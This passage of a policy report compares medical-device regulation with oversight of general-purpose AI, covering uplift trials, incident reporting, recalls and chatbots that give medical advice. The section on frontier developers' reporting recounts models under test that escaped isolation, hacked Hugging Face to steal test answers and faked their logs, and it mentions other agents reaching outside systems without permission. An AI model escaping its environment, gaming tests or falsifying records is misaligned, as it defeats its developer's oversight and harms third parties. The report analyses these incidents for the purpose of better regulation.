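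The non-inferiority design of MASAI offers a solution. A regulator could name the largest acceptable increase in success and require the developer to rule out anything larger. Suppose that 6% of people succeed without the model and the regulator wants to rule out a rise to 12%. If the model really makes no difference, a trial with an 80% chance of showing this needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 246

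people in each group, or more than three times as many in total as the laboratory trial had.

Tests for misuse should also focus on the most capable and persistent users, because they pose the most danger. A hospital, by contrast, wants to know how software affects an ordinary radiologist. In the laboratory trial, about 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although images could have helped with troubleshooting. Someone determined to cause harm might spend months learning to use the models better.

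### What developers do and what the EU Code asks for

Some developers run uplift studies before release, but the studies can be very small. In its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two, both with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. In one, participants wrote a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical errors. The 12 people with the new model made 4.3 errors on average, and the ten with an earlier model made 6.6. The six people with only the internet did significantly worse than those with the new model. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. In the other study, all ten participants had the model, and graders judged their plans no better than those from earlier models.

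Both studies used an earlier version of the model because there was too little time to test the final one. Anthropic relied on automated tests to show that the two versions had similar abilities. That is a reasonable way to apply the results to a new version, but Anthropic itself judged whether the two were similar enough. Under an FDA change control plan, the maker and the regulator would have agreed beforehand how similar the scores had to be.

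Studies also differ in what they compare the model with. The laboratory trial blocked language models for its control group, while Anthropic's stated baseline is what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. If each developer compared its new model only with the best one already on sale, each release might add little even though several together added a lot. Common standards would help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines that draw partly on clinical research.

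European rules leave the choice of method to the developer. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists human uplift studies as one example of an evaluation, alongside benchmarks and red teaming, but does not require them. It does require methods that suit the risk, and results that are reproducible and valid outside the test. For some risks, that may be hard to achieve without human participants. For harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the chapter names, a developer can hardly measure how well a model changes people's beliefs without testing it with people. But the chapter covers only systemic risks, so it gives developers little reason to run trials of everyday use like the one at Oxford.

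### Countless teams, and agents that work alone

A general-purpose model has no intended use that fixes the user, task and setting, so each kind of user and task creates a different combination of person and AI to test. Testing every combination of just 20 tasks, five kinds of user and three levels of experience with AI would take 300 trials. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its authors in a post for METR (2026). At that price, 300 trials would cost $570 million, and users would still find tasks that nobody had tested.

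An AI agent may work without a human partner. In Anthropic's study of laboratory plans, the model also wrote five plans on its own, using software tools. These had 4.0 critical errors on average, slightly fewer than the plans biologists wrote with its help. When a model does as well alone as with a person, a study of assisted novices can understate the danger, so evaluators also need to test the model alone.

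People still give agents their tasks and check the results, and researchers can test people and agents as a team. They could give reviewers a set of the agents' finished work, some of it with known faults, and measure how many faults the reviewers catch. This would be much like a reader study, with the agents' work in place of the X-rays.

Trials of general-purpose AI can also take too long. A device maker can keep selling the version it tested, so a screening programme can wait two years for results. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, after long preparation by a team of four, but companies launched four frontier models while it was running. The Center for Global Development warns that a trial can take two years or more from planning to final results, by which time the model may no longer be available.

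### Testing a sample of uses

Developers and regulators can learn something useful without testing every team. They could test a few very common uses, such as medical questions and programming, and a few that would be very dangerous. The results would apply only to those uses, so a trial of medical questions would reveal little about legal advice.

The METR post proposes laboratory trials about every six months, each covering several models, in addition to the benchmarks that developers run for every release. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do with the models. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. The author thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

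For dangerous uses, benchmarks can sometimes extend a trial's results to a later model. The EU Code has a similar rule that lets a developer treat a model as similarly safe if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a model that has already passed, and there is no other reason to expect more risk. Benchmarks can't show that a new model is more helpful, because high scores did not lead to better decisions in the Oxford trial. Helpful uses need new trials with people. Developers could repeat an online trial like Oxford's for major releases, since it needs no laboratory or two-year follow-up.

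If trials run every six months, some models will be in use before the results arrive. According to the METR post, this is acceptable when the developer keeps control of the model and can tighten its safeguards later, provided the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, so any trial of dangerous uses has to happen before then.

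## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

A developer can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model only if it learns that something has gone wrong. Device regulators rely on manufacturers and hospitals to report problems, and the EU and California now require similar reports from frontier developers. Incident reporting is probably the easiest device practice to recommend for general-purpose AI, but it has large gaps even in medicine.

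### Reports, recalls and follow-up studies

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. A manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA planned to replace it in May 2026 with a single system that also covers drugs, vaccines and food.

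A company may recall a faulty device, either by taking it back or by correcting it in place, for instance with new software. The FDA can also order a recall or withdraw the device's authorisation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the FDA's accountability arrangements for AI devices as "strong", the top of a four-point scale. That rating is based on the agency's powers and the existence of the database, not on what the reports contain.

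The FDA can require a company to study a product further after approval, but companies often don't finish these studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research by Moore and Furberg on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 study commitments and submitted another eight for review, which left 60% outstanding. These figures are for drugs and may not hold for devices. A frontier developer might have even less reason to finish such studies, because it replaces its models often.

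### What device reports miss

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI devices to MAUDE and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The reports were heavily concentrated in a few devices. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of them and a blood glucose meter with a phone app for 275, while most of the other devices had none. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but according to its breakdown by product type, no four devices could account for more than 82%.

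The two products aren't necessarily worse than the rest. Their makers may report more diligently, and MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and 32% have no date, compared with 22% for devices in general. Some reports are also in the wrong category. Two record a death, although neither account links the death to the device. In another case, the company reported an injury after an analysis of a heart scan missed a patient's disease, but later traced the mistake to a human analyst.

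More careful reporting would fix those faults, but it would do less about AI errors that nobody can recognise from a single case. Suppose software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The software hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gave the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be wrong, but no individual case would show that.

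A change in the patient population is just as hard to report. Suppose the X-ray software used to catch 90% of collapsed lungs but catches only 80% after a hospital starts to serve older patients. A hospital with 50 cases a year would go from about five misses to about ten, and each would look like the misses expected from the start. If the same thing happened at 20 hospitals, their combined misses would rise from 100 to 200, far more than chance would produce. To detect that rise, somebody would have to collect the true diagnoses from all the hospitals and count the misses, which the incident-reporting rules don't require. Nor does anyone have to report that doctors have stopped using a tool because it doesn't help them.

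Babic and colleagues suggest that makers update the FDA every three months on important changes in the training data or conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. The agency has moved a little in this direction. In its 2025 draft guidance, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, it says makers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release.

### Recalls of AI devices

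*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, or 6.3%, by November 2024. There were 182 recalls, counting each affected device separately, and 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by comparison with an earlier one. Part of that difference is probably because many AI devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

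A later study suggests that recalled devices often have no public report of a problem. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, and found no report for 22 of the 43. They matched records by company and device name, so they may have missed some.

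The reports are still somewhat informative. Companies had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, but only 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. However, the researchers recorded only whether a device had any report, so some reports may have followed the recall rather than prompted it.

According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, adverse-event reports and recalls are less common for AI devices than for other devices that took the same route to market. AI devices may be safer, or people may notice fewer of their faults, and the existing data aren't enough to tell which.

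### What frontier developers have to report

The duties of frontier developers look much like those of device makers, but the triggers are different.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA device reporting | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | The FDA | 30 days, or five in urgent cases |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | The European AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
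| California's Senate Bill 53 | Death or injury after the theft of a model or a loss of control; a catastrophe; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |

California sets a high threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition of a reportable incident.

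The European Commission's Code is also meant to prevent the gaps in data that weaken many device reports. According to its recitals, information about the causes of an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of it, so signatories agree to keep records before any incident occurs.

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested the Californian rule. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had turned off the safety filters and isolated the models from the internet. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, to steal the answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack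 to its own tests.

California officials said in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The attack injured nobody and did limited damage, so only the deception trigger could apply. That trigger requires the model to use deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the incident might not meet all of these conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Later that summer, outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes deception easier to establish, but it emerged only through an investigation. A state will often receive no report if it requires one only after deception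 has been proven.

The FDA's rule on malfunctions would suit this case better, because it depends on what would happen if the fault recurred. A similar rule for AI could cover a model escaping its test environment or breaking into a system without authorisation, if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm. A model that escapes its test environment has plainly failed, whatever its purpose. Ordinary wrong answers are harder to cover. A device malfunctions when it fails to perform as intended, but a general-purpose model has no stated intended use to judge its answers against.

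One of the models was not yet on sale, so a duty that began at release would not have covered its part in the attack. Senate Bill 53 does cover internal use to some extent. As the law firm Sidley notes, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

### What developers had reported by late 2026

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on Senate Bill 53, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. By late 2026, it had produced little public evidence. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying. Mission Local lists other incidents that the law didn't cover, including unauthorised access to outside systems by agents from Anthropic and Meta.

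OpenAI filed a serious-incident report in Europe that the AI Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

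European officials can demand information from AI providers even when the providers haven't reported an incident. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, but that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches.

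In California, the details of the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research investigators whom the company had let in. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have their own investigative powers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. In November, the state's attorney general sued the company over the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

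### What a developer can see and take back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can record every request and answer, which few device makers can do. It knows how often people use the model, so it can turn a count of failures into a rate. If someone finds that the model gives dangerous advice about a drug, the company can search past conversations for the same mistake. It can also notice when a new kind of user starts using the model, a change that a device maker may never hear about.

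These records usually end with the conversation, so they don't show whether a person followed the advice or what happened next. Agents can also tamper with them, as OpenAI's did, unless the developer keeps a copy that the agents can't alter.

Regular reports based on such records would give a regulator more information than incident reports alone. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reporting for AI developers, much as Babic and colleagues do for device makers. A developer could report every quarter how many times per million sessions its agents tried to enter systems without permission. A rising rate would be a warning even if no single attempt did serious harm. The regulator would have to set a standard counting method, because otherwise companies with better monitoring would detect more attempts and appear to have worse models.

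A hosted model is also much easier to withdraw than a device. Its developer can switch it off the day it decides to, whereas 108 of the 182 device recalls that Lee and colleagues counted were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. But customers who had built products on the model would lose them without warning, so the developer might hesitate unless it could offer a safe earlier version.

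Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see what people do with their copies or take them back. A maker of faulty scanners can write to the hospitals that bought them, but the developer of an open model doesn't know who has it. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. Reports of harm from an open model therefore have to come mainly from the people and companies that use it. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, those companies often lack the expertise and information to test the model as thoroughly as its developer could.

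Incident reporting also depends on someone noticing the harm. When a medical device fails, a doctor or nurse often sees the patient afterwards, has a professional duty to act, and works in a hospital that must report to the FDA. General-purpose models can do harm in any sector. A rejected job applicant, a fraud victim and a tenant given bad legal advice would complain to different bodies, if they complained at all, and might not know that a model was involved. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but few people could tell that a model had deceived its developer.

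Cybersecurity is an exception because many companies employ people to look for intrusions, and Hugging Face caught the attack without OpenAI's help. No comparable profession watches for bad advice or unfair decisions from AI in every sector that uses it.

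## Chatbots that give medical advice without being medical devices

The FDA's reporting rules cover only medical devices, so they usually don't apply to bad medical advice from a chatbot. Companies that sell general-purpose chatbots say their products aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment. People ask medical questions anyway, and the answers often resemble the output of a regulated device. Device law is therefore hard to apply to open-ended models, even within medicine.

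### How US law infers what a product is for

Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, but the US test of intent is objective, so the maker's private thoughts don't matter. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, officials can infer intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

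A disclaimer is therefore only one piece of evidence about how a company intends its product to be used. Labelling a blood glucose meter "for entertainment only" wouldn't help the company much, because the meter has one obvious use. A chatbot has thousands of uses, from answering tax questions to writing poetry, so its design is weak evidence that the company intends any particular one. The clearest evidence of intent is then the company's own description of the chatbot, which the company can word as it likes.

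Congress has excluded some health software from the legal definition of a device, such as programs that only support a hospital's administration or encourage a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease. Software that advises health professionals can also be exempt if it meets conditions on its inputs, outputs and recommendations, and if the professional can check the reasoning behind those recommendations. Under guidance the FDA issued in 2022, such software is a device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if it advises in an emergency, when there is no time to check the reasoning. By contrast, the FDA's briefing lists software that gives a patient a personal diagnosis or treatment recommendation among the products the agency intends to regulate.

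A chatbot can cross these lines in the middle of a conversation. The FDA gives the example of an app that looks up whether a herb and a drug interact. The agency generally leaves such apps alone because the risk is low. A generative version might go on to recommend a different herb and drug, which is treatment advice that its maker never said it would give.

### Telling a model to stay within the limits

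Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could stop a general-purpose model from giving the kind of advice a medical device gives. They used 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3, which are several generations old.

The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. It could therefore only support health professionals, and must not replace or direct their judgement. They also warned each model that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in an emergency.

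The researchers then made three requests in each of five specialties. They first asked for preventive care advice for an imaginary patient, then for help with an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally, they posed as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each conversation five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each request. They repeated everything with a longer prompt that added 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

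| Share of answers with device-like advice | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

With the short prompt, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in four preventive care answers, then replaced the text with an apology. In emergencies, both models broke the rules without being tricked, and GPT-4 broke them less often after the intern's plea. The exact percentages don't mean much, since 52% is 13 answers out of 25 and all 25 come from the same five scenarios. But the instructions clearly failed, and 48 worked examples did not reduce the overall rate of rule-breaking in emergencies.

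Weissman and his co-authors judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which seems lenient in Llama-3's case. Its published answers include "give aspirin" for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, which aspirin doesn't treat, and for stroke, which aspirin can make worse if the cause is bleeding.

More recent models still give this kind of advice. A November 2026 study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on respiratory questions. Between 96% and 99% of the answers contained an explicit recommendation about how urgently to seek care. In the high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. The study measured the quality of the advice, so it doesn't show whether newer models would obey an instruction to withhold it.

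Disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' medical answers. A study reported by EMARKETER found them in 26% of answers to medical queries in 2022 and 1% in 2025, not counting advice to see a doctor. A company can still disclaim medical use on its website, which may help it in a legal argument, but few people asking a chatbot about symptoms such as chest pain will read the disclaimer there.

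### What the FDA told its advisers

In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how the agency should oversee devices built on generative AI. The FDA's briefing described two problems that are relevant to any attempt to regulate a general-purpose model.

Nobody can test every possible input to a medical chatbot. Suppose a chatbot asks about chest pain and its answer depends on just 20 yes-or-no facts. Those facts have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and each can be phrased in different ways. The FDA notes that a small change in phrasing can change a model's answer. It concludes that testing before sale may need support from monitoring designed for the particular device.

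The other problem is that the FDA classifies devices by intended use, and it may be unable to tell where a generative product's use ends. For instance, a tool that its maker intended only for summarising consultations might insert a diagnosis that the doctor never made, and so function as a diagnostic device.

The first generative products may also be unable to use the usual route to market, which is comparison with an earlier device. The FDA thinks a generative product could fail that comparison even if its intended use is identical to the older device's, because the technology raises different questions of safety. The first maker would then need a slower route. The briefing also suggests that generative AI will sometimes be the wrong tool, for example when patients only need known facts and made-up information could hurt them.

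### From the committee to the 2026 discussion paper

The committee's second meeting, in November 2025, dealt with AI for mental health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From The Digital Health Advisory Committee*, experts wanted a clearer line between medical devices and general wellness products. They also wanted the FDA to distinguish products people buy for themselves from those a clinician prescribes and oversees.

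On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper contains 26 questions, which Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) groups under risk, review before sale, monitoring, foundation models and AI agents.

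The FDA's possible framework would rate risk on two scales: how independently a device acts, and how much harm a wrong output could do. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a process in which, before sale, a maker would show the device's competency through benchmarks and then confirm it clinically. This process could suit a product with a broad purpose better than a trial of one narrow claim would. The clinical step is very important because in the Oxford trial, good benchmark results did not lead to better decisions by the people using the chatbots.

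The developer of a general-purpose model could also file information about it with the FDA for device makers to rely on, much like the master files for off-the-shelf software. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

These approaches are not yet policy, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't address whether existing law would allow them. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two scales but says "device" must not include tools outside the legal definition. If the FDA adopts the Chamber's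 position, the framework won't cover a chatbot whose maker successfully disclaims medical use.

As of September 2026, no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. Some generative AI devices may be reaching patients another way. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a blog post summarising a report by the news site STAT, describes a federal pilot that lets medical AI reach patients first, with its safety to be proven later.

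### The Airlock workshop on intended purpose

In Britain, the AI Airlock held a workshop on the same problem on 5 February 2026. As with the Airlock's workshop on change control plans, the published account, the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, records what the participants thought and is not the regulator's policy. They discussed four questions:

- What wording separates medical from non-medical AI?
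- How can a maker show with evidence what its product's purpose is?
- Which signs in real use reveal that a product is outgrowing its purpose?
- How do new functions, links to other systems and actual use change a product's scope, and which controls work?

Two companies supplied the cases. TORTUS makes a tool that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. The company has declared it a device in the lowest risk class, which companies in Britain can do themselves. The participants tried to find where note-taking becomes help with a diagnosis. They also worried that doctors would stop checking the notes once the tool had proved accurate, which would remove the main safeguard against its errors.

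Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers an AI health coach called Nu as a wellness product and would like it to explain users' blood test results. The participants thought Nu might approach the legal boundary if it began to interpret a person's own medical data, or if Numan claimed that Nu could manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

Small differences in wording or context can affect whether a chatbot's output counts as medical. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is lifestyle advice for most people, but the participants thought it could be medical advice for a patient on obesity medication. They couldn't say whether telling a user "you are anaemic" rather than "you have low iron" would count as a diagnosis.

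They did feel that "You have this disease" would probably make a chatbot a device, whereas "You may have this disease" would not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This is a poor distinction, because a developer could train a model to add "may" to every diagnosis without changing what frightened users do next. It also fits badly with the UK rules that the MHRA summarises in the same document, under which an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson.

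The participants were firmer about disclaimers. They thought a line such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was not enough, and that regulators should look at what a product actually does and the risks it poses. Their recommendations to the MHRA included:

- clearer terms and thresholds for what counts as direct diagnosis
- risk classes that depend on how a product's outputs could affect patients' health
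- a way to report products that people use outside their stated purpose
- light oversight of wellness products that affect health but aren't devices

They asked makers to build technical guardrails, look for misuse in sources such as customer reviews, and avoid names like "Clinical Companion" for non-clinical tools. A maker whose product is close to the boundary could also publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why the product is not a device and how the maker keeps it from taking on medical functions. This would give critics something specific to check, but the MHRA could not enforce it, because its device powers don't cover products that aren't devices.

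### ChatGPT Health

A month before the workshop, OpenAI launched a product that does much of what Numan was asking about. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and health apps. OpenAI suggests using it to summarise recent blood tests before an appointment, but says it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." At launch, OpenAI did not offer the product in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

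According to the same announcement, more than 260 physicians helped shape the product's answers, including "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". That is close to triage, which chest X-ray software needs FDA clearance to perform. OpenAI says over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in 1,000 of them described an emergency and the model wrongly reassured 1% of those, 2,300 people a week would get dangerous advice.

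*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers gave the product 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. The product had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

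The result that attracted the most attention was that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers, all from four written cases about two conditions. The product underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 answers about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It did not underestimate the urgency in any of 128 further answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Including those answers would have lowered the figure to 17%.

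The answer format also affects triage results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. On the researchers' version of the asthma case, three of five models chose the emergency option at most 24% of the time when they had to reply with a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words.

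The effect reversed when the researchers tested six models on the original four emergency cases. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and 50% in free text. All the free-text answers counted as errors advised getting care the same day, which the graders scored as care within 24 to 48 hours because the scale had no same-day option.

So the 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in emergencies. A device maker and the FDA would normally agree in advance on a test's patients, format and scoring, based on the device's intended use. OpenAI doesn't say ChatGPT Health is intended for triage, so outside researchers have to choose a test themselves, and critics can always reply that people don't use the product the way it was tested.

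Another of Ramaswamy's findings is harder to dismiss because it concerns a safety feature and doesn't depend on the four-level scale. ChatGPT Health can show a crisis-line banner to people who mention suicide, but the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases about suicidal thoughts. In one case, it appeared in all 16 answers when the patient described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the team added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

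### Guardrails around a stated purpose

One remedy is to accept the maker's stated purpose and require the product to stick to it. The Airlock's participants suggested restricting answers to a list of approved uses, switching off diagnostic answers in non-clinical tools, and sending people to a professional when they describe something high-risk. This could work well for Nu, because Numan can write down what a health coach should discuss.

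Keeping a general-purpose chatbot from acting as a medical device is much harder than doing the same for software built for one task. "Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output" tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 and found that both gave device-like advice despite instructions to avoid it. A separate filter that checks each answer might work better.

An effective filter would create a worse problem, because it would withhold good advice along with bad. In that experiment, the device-like answers included giving naloxone for an opioid overdose and using an adrenaline injector for anaphylaxis, both of which bystanders do to save lives. A model that kept strictly within the non-device limits would have to omit this advice.

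The Airlock's participants also noted that people may abandon a restricted product for a general-purpose chatbot that answers freely. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. But this would work only if every developer complied, and anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions.

### Regulation by function or foreseeable use

A regulator could instead ignore the disclaimer and look at what a product does, or at what its maker can expect people to do with it. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile make the second argument in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026). They argue that no new law is needed because the FDA can already consider a product's design and what its maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people seek diagnoses, so Martin and Peile treat its failure to block such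 use as a design choice, and therefore as evidence of intent.

In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots that act like therapists should fall under medical regulation because of what they do. Ramaswamy and colleagues also suggest that consumer health AI, like medical devices, may need a safety evaluation before sale.

The best objection is that this would be hard to limit. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* warns that tools with advanced analytical abilities could automatically become devices whatever their intended use. Any capable chatbot can interpret a blood test, and its developer knows that people will ask it to. If that were enough to make a chatbot a medical device, nearly every general-purpose model would be one, and its developer would need evidence for every disease and every kind of patient.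 No developer could supply that, so the FDA would have to ban the models, approve them on thin evidence or ignore its own rule.

The objection has less force against a product that a company builds and promotes for health. The FDA could treat ChatGPT Health, but not ordinary ChatGPT, as a device, because the health section has its own name and features and a much smaller range of uses. But OpenAI could then close that section, and people would take the same questions to the ordinary chatbot, without the extra privacy protections. A rule that covers only dedicated health products therefore gives companies a reason not to build them.

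### Licensing AI like a clinician

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025), Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra ask whether it is time to license AI as society licenses clinicians. They start by observing that the FDA's framework has mostly handled narrow, well-defined tasks. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would go much further and let AI prescribe medicines without a human's approval.

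CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* proposes that a developer get a licence for its base model, with the licensing authority defining the model's scope of practice and minimum performance levels. The scope could be far broader than a device's intended use, such as adult primary care. Family doctors see patients without having been tested on every disease, and a licence would extend the same trust to a model.

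Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* outlines "digital boards" that would handle complaints. The boards could put a model on probation, order a patch or more guardrails, or suspend its licence, and they would keep a public list of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for mistakes in high-risk functions, while developers would be liable where the model works more independently on lower-risk tasks. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance.

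Penn LDI notes that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter endorse the idea, especially for clinical agents that set their own goals and act without supervision. The competency tests in the FDA's discussion paper somewhat resemble a licensing exam. In the United States, the states license doctors, and some legal experts in Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

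Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in an editorial in the same journal, call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" but doubt that it will be easy to decide who is responsible for a model or to find regulators with enough expertise.

A deeper objection is that a board can infer less from a model's exam results than from a person's. A doctor who recognises a stroke and anaphylaxis will almost certainly also see that an asthma attack is dangerous when four doses from an inhaler haven't helped. In Ramaswamy's test, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the stroke or anaphylaxis but usually underestimated the asthma attack. Even if the answer format explains part of that, a board couldn't safely assume that a model that passes on a sample of cases will handle the rest. A developer may also replace a licensed model within months, whereas a doctor remains the same person after the exam.

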